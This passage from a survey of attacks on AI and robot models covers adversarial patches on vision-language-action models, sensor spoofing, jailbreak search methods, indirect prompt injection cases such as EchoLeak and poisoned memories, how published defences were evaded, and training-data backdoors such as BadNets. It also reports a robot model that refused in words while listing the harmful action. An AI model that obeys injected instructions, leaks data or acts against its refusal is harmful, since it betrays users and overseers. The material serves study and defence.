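An attacker who cannot query the target at all needs a patch that transfers from a model they do have. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, computed patches on OpenVLA and tried them on models whose weights they did not use. They mainly attacked the features that the image encoder produces, before the model has chosen an action. They had found that a linear map from one model's features to another's explained about 65% of the variation. If $\Delta z$ is the change that a patch causes in the attacker's model and $\Delta g$ the change in the target, then

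$$\lVert\Delta g\rVert_2 \;\geq\; \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\lVert\Delta z\rVert_2 - \varepsilon$$

where $A$ is the linear map, $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the least it stretches any vector, and $\varepsilon$ bounds the part that the map does not explain. A large enough shift in one model therefore guarantees some shift in the other. The bound is of little use if $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is close to zero, and shifted features do not have to mean a failed task. The method also draws the model's attention from the important words of the instruction to the patch.

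Lu and colleagues ran 400 simulated trials for each figure below. The first two targets are derived from OpenVLA, while π0 is a VLA with a different design and training data.

| Target | Success without patch | Patch computed on simulator images | Patch computed on real-robot recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per task group | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
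| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

Attacks transferred well within the model family and poorly outside it. Transfer within a family is still a practical risk because many developers fine-tune the same public model on private data, and keeping the fine-tuned weights secret does not hide the public model they started from. Larger patches were also more effective. The patches in the table cover about 5% of the image. Against the separate OpenVLA-OFT models, the task success rate was 79.75% with a patch covering 3% of the image and 20.75% with one covering 10%.

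### Textures on the objects themselves

A flat patch works best from the viewpoint for which the attacker computed it. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the surface colours of the object that the robot has to handle, so the pattern turns with the object. The physics simulator behind LIBERO cannot calculate how a change in the object's colour would alter the robot's action. *Tex3D* therefore draws the object in a second graphics program that can pass gradients back, matches its position, camera and lighting to the simulator's, and pastes the resulting image into the simulated scene.

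They also gave more weight to the moments that decide a task. In one example run, frames around the grasp got a weight of 0.90 and the opening frames 0.20, since a failed grasp usually ruins everything after it. With full access to each model, the textures raised the average failure rate in simulation as follows:

| Model | Normal surface | Random noise on surface | Adversarial texture |
|---|---|---|---|
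| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 88.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 76.0% |
| π0 | 4.6% | 10.7% | 71.8% |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 69.3% |

The newer models are better at the tasks and somewhat harder to attack, but all of them fail more than two thirds of the time. Textures computed on OpenVLA also made π0 fail in 34.5% to 44.1% of runs, depending on the task group, a much larger effect than Lu and colleagues got with a flat patch. This may be because the robot has to look at the object it is about to grasp, whereas the model can pay less attention to a patch elsewhere on the table.

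### Patches that change the model's reasoning

Some VLAs produce intermediate reasoning before they act. InstructVLA writes out subtasks, GraspVLA draws a box around the object it intends to grasp, and MolmoAct sketches the gripper's path. Developers hoped that this reasoning would make robots easier to inspect. To test how strongly the reasoning controls the action, Huang and colleagues gave each model the instruction for one task and the reasoning for another. GraspVLA completed the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never completed the task in the instruction. In the other two models, neither the instruction nor the reasoning clearly dominated.

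TRAP exploits the link between a model's reasoning and its actions. The attacker leaves the user's instruction unchanged and computes a patch that makes both the false reasoning and the matching action more likely. Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the robot completes the attacker's task, which is much harder than making it fail. In simulation, the white-box attack succeeded in 75.8% of runs on GraspVLA, 48.1% on MolmoAct and 33.7% on InstructVLA. A patch that targeted only the action had an average success rate of 5.5% across the three models.

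When the patch targeted only InstructVLA's reasoning, the model generated the attacker's subtasks, but the arm often got stuck repeating movements and only 4% of attacks succeeded. TRAP also transferred poorly, even between versions of the same model, with success falling from 48% to 18% on MolmoAct and from 33% to 9% on InstructVLA.

### How much of this happens on real robots

Most of the evidence comes from simulators. Wang and colleagues ran 2,000 simulated trials for each patch but only 100 on a real arm. All four groups did try their attacks on hardware, with these results:

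| Attack | Goal | Simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat patch, Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Disrupt the task | 100% | Just over 43% of 100 runs |
| Transferred patch, Lu and colleagues | Make the task fail | 94% on the most affected model | All runs, in three tasks tried three times |
| Object texture, Chen and colleagues | Make the task fail | 69% to 88%, depending on the model | About 67%, with 100 runs per task |
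| Reasoning patch on GraspVLA, Huang and colleagues | Complete the attacker's task | 76% | 5 of 15 runs; 17 to 19 of 50 with objects on the patch |

In the cases with enough runs to judge, attacks are considerably weaker on real hardware but still effective. The rows are not directly comparable, partly because robots fail some tasks even without an attack, which makes attacks intended to cause failure look stronger than they are.

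Huang and colleagues asked the robot to pick up a carrot and used a patch to try to make it take a knife instead. The patch corrupted at least one reasoning step in 13 of 15 runs, but the full attack succeeded in only 5. When they used the patch as a tablecloth with objects on top, an undisguised optimised pattern succeeded in 19 of 50 runs, and one that resembled an ordinary picture succeeded only slightly less often, in 17.

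In Chen and colleagues' tests on a real robot arm, a flat patch caused failure in 40.8% to 50.8% of runs, depending on where it lay. Optimising the same kind of patch over random changes, a technique called expectation over transformation, raised the failure rate to between 49.8% and 56.6%, which gives a rough idea of how much the technique helps an attacker.

### Drawing a drone closer

A physical attack can also exploit how a robot responds to its own measurements. *FlyTrap* (2025) presents an attack on camera drones that follow a person. Such a drone can estimate distance from the target's size in the image. If a pattern makes the tracking software draw too small a box around the person, the drone will overestimate the distance and fly closer.

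In *FlyTrap*, the attacker carries an umbrella with a computed pattern that draws a drone closer. The umbrella looks different as the drone approaches, so the pattern has to work at a range of distances. The researchers tested the attack in flight, with the drone reacting to its own camera, on systems they could inspect and on commercial drones from DJI and HoverAir. A drone that comes too close can crash, or the attacker may be able to catch it.

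### False signals

In all these attacks the camera records the scene correctly, but in sensor spoofing the attacker falsifies the sensor's measurements. Gong and colleagues count spoofing among the established threats to conventional robots, which robots with foundation models inherit.

A LiDAR, or laser rangefinder, is a clear example. It sends out a short pulse of light in a known direction and times the echo. Light travels to the object and back, so the distance is

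$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ the delay. An echo after 200 billionths of a second means that the object is 30 metres away. Now suppose an attacker shines a pulse of their own into the sensor 100 billionths of a second after the sensor fired. The sensor cannot tell whose light it has received, and records a point 15 metres away. By repeating this for neighbouring directions, the attacker builds up a cluster of points in empty space. The robot's object detector may classify the cluster as an obstacle, and the planner then brakes or steers around it.

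An attacker who sends false points to a lidar sensor must place them carefully to fool the driving system's detector. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Xiao and colleagues found that placing the points blindly did not work. They then calculated where to place them, much as other attackers calculate pixel changes, and succeeded in about 75% of attempts. An attacker on the street also has to hit a small, moving sensor with precise timing, and some sensors vary their pulses to make false echoes easier to reject.

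Satellite positioning has a similar weakness, because many civilian signals carry no proof of who sent them. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of faint radio signals. A stronger transmitter nearby can imitate these signals and gradually shift the position that a drone or delivery robot calculates. Attackers can also send a robot what seem to be spoken commands without people nearby hearing them. Microphone electronics slightly distort very high frequencies, so an attacker can design an ultrasonic signal that this distortion turns into speech inside the device.

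### Defences and their limits

The simplest defence is to filter the image before it reaches the model. Chen and colleagues tried compressing images, adding noise, blurring them and reducing the number of colour levels, but OpenVLA still failed about 87% of the time. This is unsurprising, since an attacker who optimises an attack to withstand blur and changes in brightness has already prepared for similar filters.

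A defender can instead search the image for a patch and cover it. This works best against garish patterns. Attackers have responded with tablecloths that look like ordinary pictures, and with textures close to an object's normal colours. Covering such a texture would also hide the object the robot is supposed to pick up.

Sensor fusion, which combines several kinds of measurement, makes attacks harder. A printed pattern that hides a chair from a camera does not remove the chair's LiDAR echo, and a false satellite position may contradict measurements from the robot's wheels and motion sensors. But sensors also disagree when there is no attack, for example about a glass door, so engineers have to tolerate some difference. An attacker can stay within that tolerance by shifting a false position slowly. If the robot is designed to stop whenever its sensors disagree, an attacker can also stop it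 by causing a disagreement.

Checks that compare sensor frames over time look for objects that appear from nowhere or move impossibly fast. They work better against flickering LiDAR points than against stickers, because a sticker on a table is there from the first frame and doesn't move.

Unlike ordinary image classifiers, robots also have joint sensors that measure where the arm is, and the robot can compare this with what the camera seems to show. Wang and colleagues proposed such a check in 2024, and the 2026 work on visual-proprioceptive consistency bases a defence on it. Lu and colleagues say their patches avoid imitating objects, but the 2026 analysis found that they have similar robot-like effects inside the model. The check may therefore detect a patch even if no person would mistake it for a robot. It should help less against TRAP, which can leave the model's view of the arm intact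 and change only which object the robot reaches for.

To detect the attacks in TRAP, Huang and colleagues compare the model's reasoning with the user's instruction. If the user asked for a carrot, a separate detector finds the carrot and checks whether the box in the model's reasoning surrounds it. Such checks rejected 87% to 93% of attacks and took 3 to 202 milliseconds, depending on the form of the reasoning. They also rejected 13% to 23% of normal runs, which would be a serious nuisance in daily use. An attacker who knows about the check could try to compute a patch that also defeats the detector.

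Robust training would address the weakness in the model itself. Lu and colleagues consider adversarial training prohibitively expensive for large VLAs, and it would also require a lot of robot data. Chen and colleagues recommend training on more varied scenes, which is easier but prepares the model more for natural variation than for a computed attack.

Certified defences are even further from practical use on robots. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 7,500 colour values. Changing each by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 would produce an $\ell_2$ distance of about 8.7, nearly three times the largest radius that Cohen and colleagues reported for photographs. Their certificate also covers only one answer about one image. A robot takes hundreds of images in a single task, and Liu and colleagues list guarantees for whole trajectories among the open problems.

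## Malicious instructions: jailbreaks and prompt injection

A patch or a false echo makes a model misjudge what is in front of it. An attacker can also write a plain instruction that a foundation model reads correctly and follows. Small predictive models are not open to this attack because their task is fixed once training ends. If a spammer writes "classify this message as legitimate" in an email, a spam filter counts those words like any others, so they may shift the email's score but cannot change the filter's task.

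A language model receives its instructions and the material to work on in the same input. The software around the model marks where each part begins, and developers train models to treat the parts differently. But the markers are also tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes, and the model learns in training how much weight to give them. A sentence in a document can still affect the answer as much as a sentence from the user. Programmers largely solved SQL injection by sending commands and visitors' data to the database separately, but language models have no separate channel for commands.

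### Who supplies the text

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the developer, from prompt injections, in which a third party works against the user. According to the paper, jailbreaks mostly aim to produce content that could harm the public, while injections target particular users, for example by leaking their data, deleting their files or sending email in their name.

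Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections have to look for different things. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot wants something the developer has forbidden, so a filter can at least look for forbidden topics. An injected sentence may only ask an agent to forward an email, which the user might well request themselves. The defence can instead recognise the injection by its source, since an agent should not take instructions from a web page. A system that always identified the source of each sentence could stop many injections but few jailbreaks, because jailbreaks arrive through the channel meant for instructions.

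### Optimised suffixes

People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, often by wrapping a forbidden request in a story or a role. Zou, Wang and colleagues automated the work in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They added a short suffix to the request and searched for the tokens that made a compliant answer most likely:

$$\max_{s_1,\dots,s_{20}} \; \log p_\theta\big(y^* \mid q,\, s_1,\dots,s_{20}\big)$$

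Here $q$ is the forbidden request, $s_1$ to $s_{20}$ are the tokens of the suffix, and $y^*$ is the opening of an answer that complies. The opening is usually enough because a model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Once the model has begun to comply, it is more likely to continue than to refuse.

The objective is nearly the same as for a perturbed image, but the attacker must choose whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. The method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), calculates a gradient as if tokens could vary smoothly and uses it to shortlist promising replacements. It then runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the best. According to Nasr and colleagues, one search for a suffix takes 500 steps of 512 trials each, or 256,000 trials.

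Zou and colleagues computed suffixes on open models and tried them on closed ones. Most attempts worked on GPT-3.5, but only about 2% worked on Claude 2. The method now poses little practical threat. Its suffixes tend to look like gibberish, which a filter can detect. Nasr and colleagues also call gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommend searching among ordinary sentences instead.

One such method is PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. One language model writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a third model scores the answer from 1 (harmless) to 10 (a full jailbreak). The first model then uses the score to write a better prompt. The attacker doesn't need the target's weights, and the resulting prompts are sentences a person could say aloud.

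### From a document to a data leak

In *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described injection through documents and web pages, which they called indirect prompt injection. They planted instructions in material that an application would later retrieve, and demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they had built.

The planted text first has to reach the model. Many assistants search a collection of documents and pass only the best matches to the model. Xu and Parhi (2025), in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*, explain how the PoisonedRAG attack gets through this search. The attacker writes a text in two parts. One part resembles a question a user is likely to ask, so the search selects the text. The other part leads the model to the attacker's answer. PoisonedRAG plants false facts rather than instructions, but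 an injected instruction must also be retrieved before it can affect the model.

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security documented EchoLeak, a complete attack, from malicious email to data leak, on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. The attacker sent an employee an email whose instructions seemed to address a human reader, which got it past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections. The employee did not have to open it. When they later asked Copilot a question about their work, its search could return the email together with internal documents, putting the attacker's instructions and the company's secrets in the same input.

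The instructions told the model to put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. To display the answer, the employee's software requested the image, and the request carried the details out of the company. Microsoft had tried to block outside links and images, but Aim Security found a way around the block through one of Microsoft's own services. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

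The leak happened because the assistant could read private data, take in text from strangers and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities would have prevented it. But an email assistant that cannot read strangers' emails is not much use, so developers usually try to restrict how it can send information out.

### Instructions that stay in memory

An injection normally stops working when the document containing it leaves the model's input. But if the agent keeps notes for later conversations, the attacker can try to get an instruction into them. In September 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this on ChatGPT's Mac app. Text from an untrusted website made the model store a false memory containing an instruction to send what the user wrote to Rehberger's server, and this instruction applied in each new conversation. OpenAI closed the route by which the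 data left, but preventing outside text from creating a memory is a separate problem.

If several people share an agent, the attacker may be another user. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated MINJA, an attack in which someone with no direct access to an agent's memory plants harmful records through ordinary queries. The agent saves its own misleading reasoning as experience and retrieves it when another person asks something similar.

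Liu and colleagues point out that an agent may also summarise its memories or turn them into reusable skills. The malicious instruction can then survive in new words even after an operator deletes the document that carried it. There is little evidence on how long such effects last. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 22 experimental studies of attacks on agents, all with released code or data. Memory attacks were fairly common, but few studies followed an attack over a long period.

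### Refusal training, filters and ranked instructions

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples of such requests paired with refusals, and by rewarding refusals in later training. This makes the model less likely to comply, but training can cover only some of the ways a person might phrase a request. Refusal training also does little against an injected instruction to do something harmless in itself.

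A developer can also place a classifier before the model to check its input, or after it to check its output. Classifiers are easy to add because the main model stays the same. But they have the same weaknesses as other predictive models, and an attacker can look for wording that gets past the classifier and still works on the language model.

A more direct defence against prompt injection is to rank instructions by their source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above any text from a tool. The training examples included conflicts in which the model had to ignore the lower-ranking text. StruQ, a related defence, reserves special markers for the real instructions and trains the model to ignore any instructions in the data. In both defences the model learns this ranking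 from training, so it may still treat text that sounds enough like the developer's instructions as if it came from the developer.

### How the defences did against adaptive attackers

Most developers had tested their defences on fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead designed attacks for each of 12 published defences. Each attack repeatedly proposed candidate texts, scored them and used the best to produce the next candidates. One version used gradients, another used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write texts that worked, and a third used a language model to vary the best texts so far. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

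| Defence | How it works | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the parts of the input, or repeat the user's request after the document | Agent carries out the injected task | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective text to the prompt | Harmful answer | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Harmful answer | 100% |
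| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore orders in data | Model outputs a phrase chosen by the attacker | Every case tried |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | Agent carries out the injected task | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers for malicious text | Injection works without detection | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier for malicious text | Injection works without detection | 71% |
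| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | Agent carries out the injected task | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the document. If the model fails, the document probably contains an injection. The attack got past this test and made the main model do a different task, with over 80% accuracy.

Several of these defences had looked nearly perfect against fixed attacks. Fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, while the adaptive attack reached 96% on the same benchmark. Many successful texts presented the malicious step as a routine procedure that had to come before the user's task, so they did not look like attacks, and repeating the user's task did not help. The attack on StruQ mostly imitated the developer's instructions.

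Knowing how a defence works helps an attacker evade it. MELON, for example, runs the agent once as normal and once with the user's request replaced by an order to summarise the documents. If the agent makes the same tool calls both times, the documents must have caused them. An attacker who knows this can write an instruction that applies only when the agent is not summarising.

Nasr and colleagues allowed the attacker a lot of computation, and in the tests of classifiers the search could see the classifier's confidence scores. A stranger who sends one email has neither advantage. But the human attackers, who often had limited information, succeeded in every scenario of a selected subset, while the automated search succeeded in 69%, so the results are not just an effect of unlimited computing power. The success rates for different defences are not comparable, because the researchers tested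 each defence the way its developers had. The researchers accept that classifiers are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

Later tests show that an attacker's success depends heavily on the number of attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic published results on strong injection attacks from the security company Gray Swan. About 5% of single attempts succeeded. With 10 attempts, an attacker succeeded in about a third of cases, and with 100 attempts, in 63%. The model must resist some of the attacks much more reliably than others, because 100 attempts would almost always be enough if each had an independent 5% chance. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an attacking model reads each response and changes its approach. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was 0% to 1%, so a test with a single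 attempt per scenario would have missed anything the attacker gained by adapting.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

If a model cannot reliably ignore orders in a document, a developer can design the system so that those orders have no effect. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called CaMeL. CaMeL was not among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

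CaMeL uses two language models. One receives the user's request but never the documents, and writes a short program that lists the tool calls to make. The other cannot call tools and only extracts values from the documents, such as a name or a date, for the program to use. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send the minutes of a meeting to the address in Bob's last message. The first model writes a program that finds the message, extracts an address, fetches the minutes and sends them. If the message also contains an order to delete all files, the files aren't deleted, because the program has no such step and the model that read the order has no tools. But whoever wrote the message can still supply a false address. The interpreter therefore checks a policy before it sends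 anything, for example that confidential minutes may go only to people who already have access to them. If the address fails the check, the system can block the email or ask the user.

The protection does not depend on either model recognising an attack, so rewording the injection does not weaken it. It holds as long as the interpreter has no faults and the policies cover the harm in question. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77%, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without a defence, and used nearly three times as many tokens.

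The average loss of seven percentage points is modest, but it is uneven across tasks. CaMeL has the most trouble when the next step depends on what a document says. If a user asks an agent to do whatever is on the to-do list in a certain file, nobody can write the whole program before reading the file. Someone also has to write the policies, and users who must approve many actions may stop reading what they approve. The design does not protect the content of text, so a malicious review can still lead to a false summary. It also does not address users who want forbidden answers.

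### Jailbreaking a robot

Chatbot jailbreaks often achieve little against a robot. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran et al., 2024) found that the chatbot jailbreak PAIR tended to produce requests for information, such as a tutorial, when the attacker needed a movement. When PAIR did produce robot code, the code often called functions that the robot did not have.

Their method, RoboPAIR, adds two things. The attacking model receives a list of the robot's real functions and examples of harmful actions, and another model scores whether the robot could run the resulting code. The loop stops only when both the harm and the code score high enough, or after ten rounds. Robey and colleagues tried it on robots to which they had different degrees of access:

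| System | Language model | Attacker's access |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, a self-driving model tested on seven video clips | Dolphins itself | Full, including weights |
| Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics | GPT-4o as planner | Partial: the functions that the planner can call |
| Go2, a commercial robot dog from Unitree | GPT-3.5 | Voice commands only |

The robots refused direct requests for harmful actions, such as delivering a bomb, spying on people or driving into them. With RoboPAIR, the attack success rate often reached 100% on all three systems. These 2024 systems used old language models, and Dolphins produced driving plans for recorded video rather than controlling a moving car.

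*POEX* (2024) examined why a harmful plan may not produce a harmful movement. As *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) summarises it, many jailbreaks produce plans that look dangerous but fail because they call functions that do not exist, contain logical errors or require movements the robot cannot make. The *POEX* attack therefore also checks that the robot can execute the plan.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

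Language models that control robots usually return a structured record, with one field for what the robot says and another for the functions it should call. In *BadRobot*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that the two fields can contradict each other. When asked to attack someone with a knife, a GPT-3.5 model apologised in the speech field but listed the movement in the function field. The robot's software runs whatever is in the function field, so the refusal in the speech field does not prevent the movement.

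Zhang and colleagues attribute this to refusal training, which concentrates on conversation. A model may therefore be worse at recognising harm when it writes code or lists of functions. If so, the robot would pass a safety test that checks only the model's spoken answer.

*BadRobot* describes two other attacks. In a contextual jailbreak, the user gives the robot a role in which harmful behaviour fits. In conceptual deception, the user describes only the movements that lead to the harm, without naming it. For example, a model that refuses to poison someone may agree to put a certain substance into that person's mouth. The attackers were ordinary users with voice access. The researchers wrote 277 malicious requests and tested the attacks on several robot planning systems, including Code as Policies, and on a real robot arm.

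Conceptual deception still works on a much newer model. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports a 2026 benchmark by Yeke and colleagues, RoboJailBench, which includes tests of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview. RoboGuard, a safeguard that checks plans against safety rules, cut RoboPAIR's success rate from 81.11% to 31.11%. Conceptual deception succeeded 94.44% of the time even with RoboGuard. A safeguard's success against one attack may therefore be little evidence that it protects against another.

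### Text attacks on vision-language-action models

Many VLAs were never trained to refuse anything, so an attacker only has to find text that produces the movement they want. *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jones, Robey et al., 2025) adapts suffix search to find such text. OpenVLA, for example, represents each action as tokens, so $y^*$ in the formula above can be a particular movement instead of the opening of a harmful answer.

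According to the summary in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), such text can make commonly used VLAs produce any action in their range, and the effect often lasts for many steps. A VLA receives the written task again with every new camera image, so text inserted once stays in the input. The attacker needs access to the task text and, for a gradient search, to the model's weights. The attack gives finer control than jailbreaking a planner, but the ability to force particular movements does not necessarily let the attacker make the robot complete a complicated task of their choice.

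A text filter does little to protect a robot from malicious instructions, because it has no information about the robot's surroundings. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B et al., 2026) gives the example of an order to move forward, which is safe in an open space but dangerous near a cliff or a person.

### Signs that a robot reads correctly

An attacker who cannot speak to a robot can place written instructions where its camera will see them. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put signs with readable text in view of vehicles and drones that used a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to make decisions. The attack depends on the model reading the sign correctly, unlike a patch that alters pixels to confuse a model.

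Burbano and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the task and the developer's instructions and can query the model, but cannot see its weights. They searched for both the wording and the appearance of the sign, including its colours, and chose signs that worked across many images. They then tested the signs on new images, using GPT-4o and a smaller open model, InternVL. Success means that the model gave the answer the attacker wanted:

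| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone looking for a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Car choosing a manoeuvre | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Real small vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Real small vehicle, sign beside the obstacle | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

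InternVL often makes the same mistake without a sign, so the sign raised its rate in the driving test by only about 18 points. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its better reading. Better perception might help against patches, but it can make this attack easier.

The figures for the small vehicle measure the model's decisions on photographs from its camera, not collision rates. In a flight simulator, where each decision affected the drone's movement, a sign on a debris-covered roof diverted the drone to that roof in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the drone always chose the clear roof.

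Both the wording and the appearance of the signs mattered. In the landing test on GPT-4o, signs with well-chosen words succeeded 25.5% of the time in plain black and white, and 72.75% of the time when the search also chose the colours. Signs with badly chosen words succeeded only 6.3% of the time, even with optimised colours. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in examples, so people nearby may not understand the instructions meant for the robot.

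GPT-4o's explanations show that it identified the danger. In one case, its output included a warning that the small vehicle could hit something by moving forward, but still recommended moving forward because the sign suggested that this was safe. Other attacks use cues in the surroundings instead of direct orders. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* reports that one such attack, Shawshank, had 2.5 times the success rate of *BadRobot*.

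### Which source may give orders

A filter for malicious text would probably let "proceed" or "turn left" through, and it should, because the words are harmless and a vehicle's owner may say them at any time. The attacker's sign is a problem because the person who put it up has no right to direct the vehicle. Liu and colleagues call this a problem of semantic authority. A robot has to know both what a text means and which of the robot's goals, skills and safety rules that text may change.

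A robot cannot ignore all the writing around it. A delivery robot has to read door numbers, and a self-driving car has to obey stop signs, which are orders from someone other than its owner. Developers therefore need rules for each kind of source. A delivery robot may use a door number to find where a parcel goes but may not take a new task from it. An official road sign may restrict how a car drives, but the car then has to distinguish official signs from imitations, which can be difficult when someone prints a convincing notice.

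Some of the signs in *CHAI* contained false statements rather than orders. The sign on the dangerous roof said that it was safe to land there, and another labelled a civilian car as a police car. A rule that only the owner may give orders would not stop either attack, because the drone would still be following its owner's order, but with false information. The robot needs other evidence to guard against false statements, such as a check of the roof that does not rely on the sign.

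Comparing the robot's plan with the original command can stop some of these attacks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that Samarakoon and colleagues (2026) used a second call to a vision-language model to make this comparison, which substantially reduced successful attacks from text in the scene. The check works best when the text leads to a plan the user clearly did not ask for. It should help less when the plan fits the command, such as when a drone is told to land and lands on the wrong roof.

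CaMeL's separation of orders from data should in principle work for a robot with a separate planner. The planner would fix the steps from the owner's request, and text in the scene could supply only a destination or the name of an object. But a robot often has to change its plan because of what it sees, like the agent that has to read a to-do list first. The separation is harder still in a VLA, because a single network processes both the owner's order and the scene.

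Even perfect records of where each text came from would not show who counts as an authorised user. The attackers in *BadRobot* used only their voices. A household robot that takes spoken commands may hear its owner, a child, a visitor and a television in the same room, so its developer has to decide in advance which of them it should obey and for which tasks.

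## Poisoned training data and backdoors

Jailbreaks and injected instructions act on a finished model, but an attacker can also influence what a model learns during training. This attacker doesn't have to be present when the model makes mistakes, and every copy of the model has the same flaw. The goal may be to make the model worse in general or to plant a backdoor, which does nothing until its trigger appears.

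### Spam filters and support vector machines

SpamBayes, the statistical spam filter in the early taxonomies, scores each word by comparing how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. In simplified form, the score of a word $w$ is

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{s(w)}{s(w)+h(w)}$$

where $s(w)$ is the share of spam messages that contain the word and $h(w)$ the share of legitimate ones. Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 messages of each kind, and "invoice" appears in 10 spam messages and 50 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.17, so it counts as a sign of legitimate mail. An attacker now sends 100 messages that each contain a whole dictionary, and the user marks them as spam. "Invoice" then appears in 110 of 5,100 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.68. The same happens to thousands of other ordinary words, so the filter starts to block ordinary mail.

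Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested this attack in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) and found that control of 1% of the training messages was enough to make SpamBayes useless. Checking the labels would not have helped, because the attack messages were correctly labelled as spam. Training the filter with and without each new message, and discarding any message that made the filter noticeably worse, worked better. This caught the dictionary messages but missed messages written to block one particular email, which had little effect on how the filter handled other mail.

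An attacker can also calculate the most damaging example. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them, and only the examples close to the boundary or on the wrong side determine where it lies. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov looked for a single training example $x_c$, with a false label $y_c$, that would do the most harm:

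$$\max_{x_c} \; L\big(D_{\text{val}},\, \theta^*\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \, L_{\text{train}}\big(D \cup \{(x_c, y_c)\},\, \theta\big)$$

Here $D$ is the clean training data, $D_{\text{val}}$ a separate set for measuring errors, and $\theta^*$ the model that results from training. Choosing the poisoned example is harder than perturbing an image for a finished model, because the model changes whenever the attacker moves the example. Biggio and colleagues calculated how the decision boundary would shift and moved the example in the direction that raised the error fastest. On handwritten digits, one such example in a training set of about 100 raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

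### The BadNets image backdoor

Both of these attacks make a model visibly worse, so its operator may notice and retrain it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an attack that avoids this visible decline in performance. It targets developers who pay an outside company to train a network or download one trained by someone else.

The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a few bright pixels in the corner of an image. They add it to copies of some training images and relabel those copies with the answer they want. They train the network as usual on the clean and altered images, then test it on both kinds. On clean images, it should be as accurate as an ordinary network. On images with the trigger, it should give the chosen answer.

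On handwritten digits, the backdoored network's error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an ordinary network's. It gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of images with the trigger. The attack still worked when altered images made up only 10% of the training data. Gu and colleagues also trained a detector of US road signs that classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the stop signs had a small sticker on them. It made the same mistake with a real stop sign after they stuck a yellow Post-it note on it.

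The backdoor reduces accuracy so little because clean images don't contain the trigger. The network can learn the usual answer for those images and a different answer for images with the trigger. The backdoor also partly survived when Gu and colleagues retrained the US network to recognise Swedish signs. The trigger no longer produced one chosen answer, but it lowered accuracy by 25% on average.

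### Training data from the open web

The developer of a small model may know where every training example came from. Developers of foundation models collect text and images from millions of websites, so an attacker who controls some of those pages can supply training data without breaking into the developer's systems.

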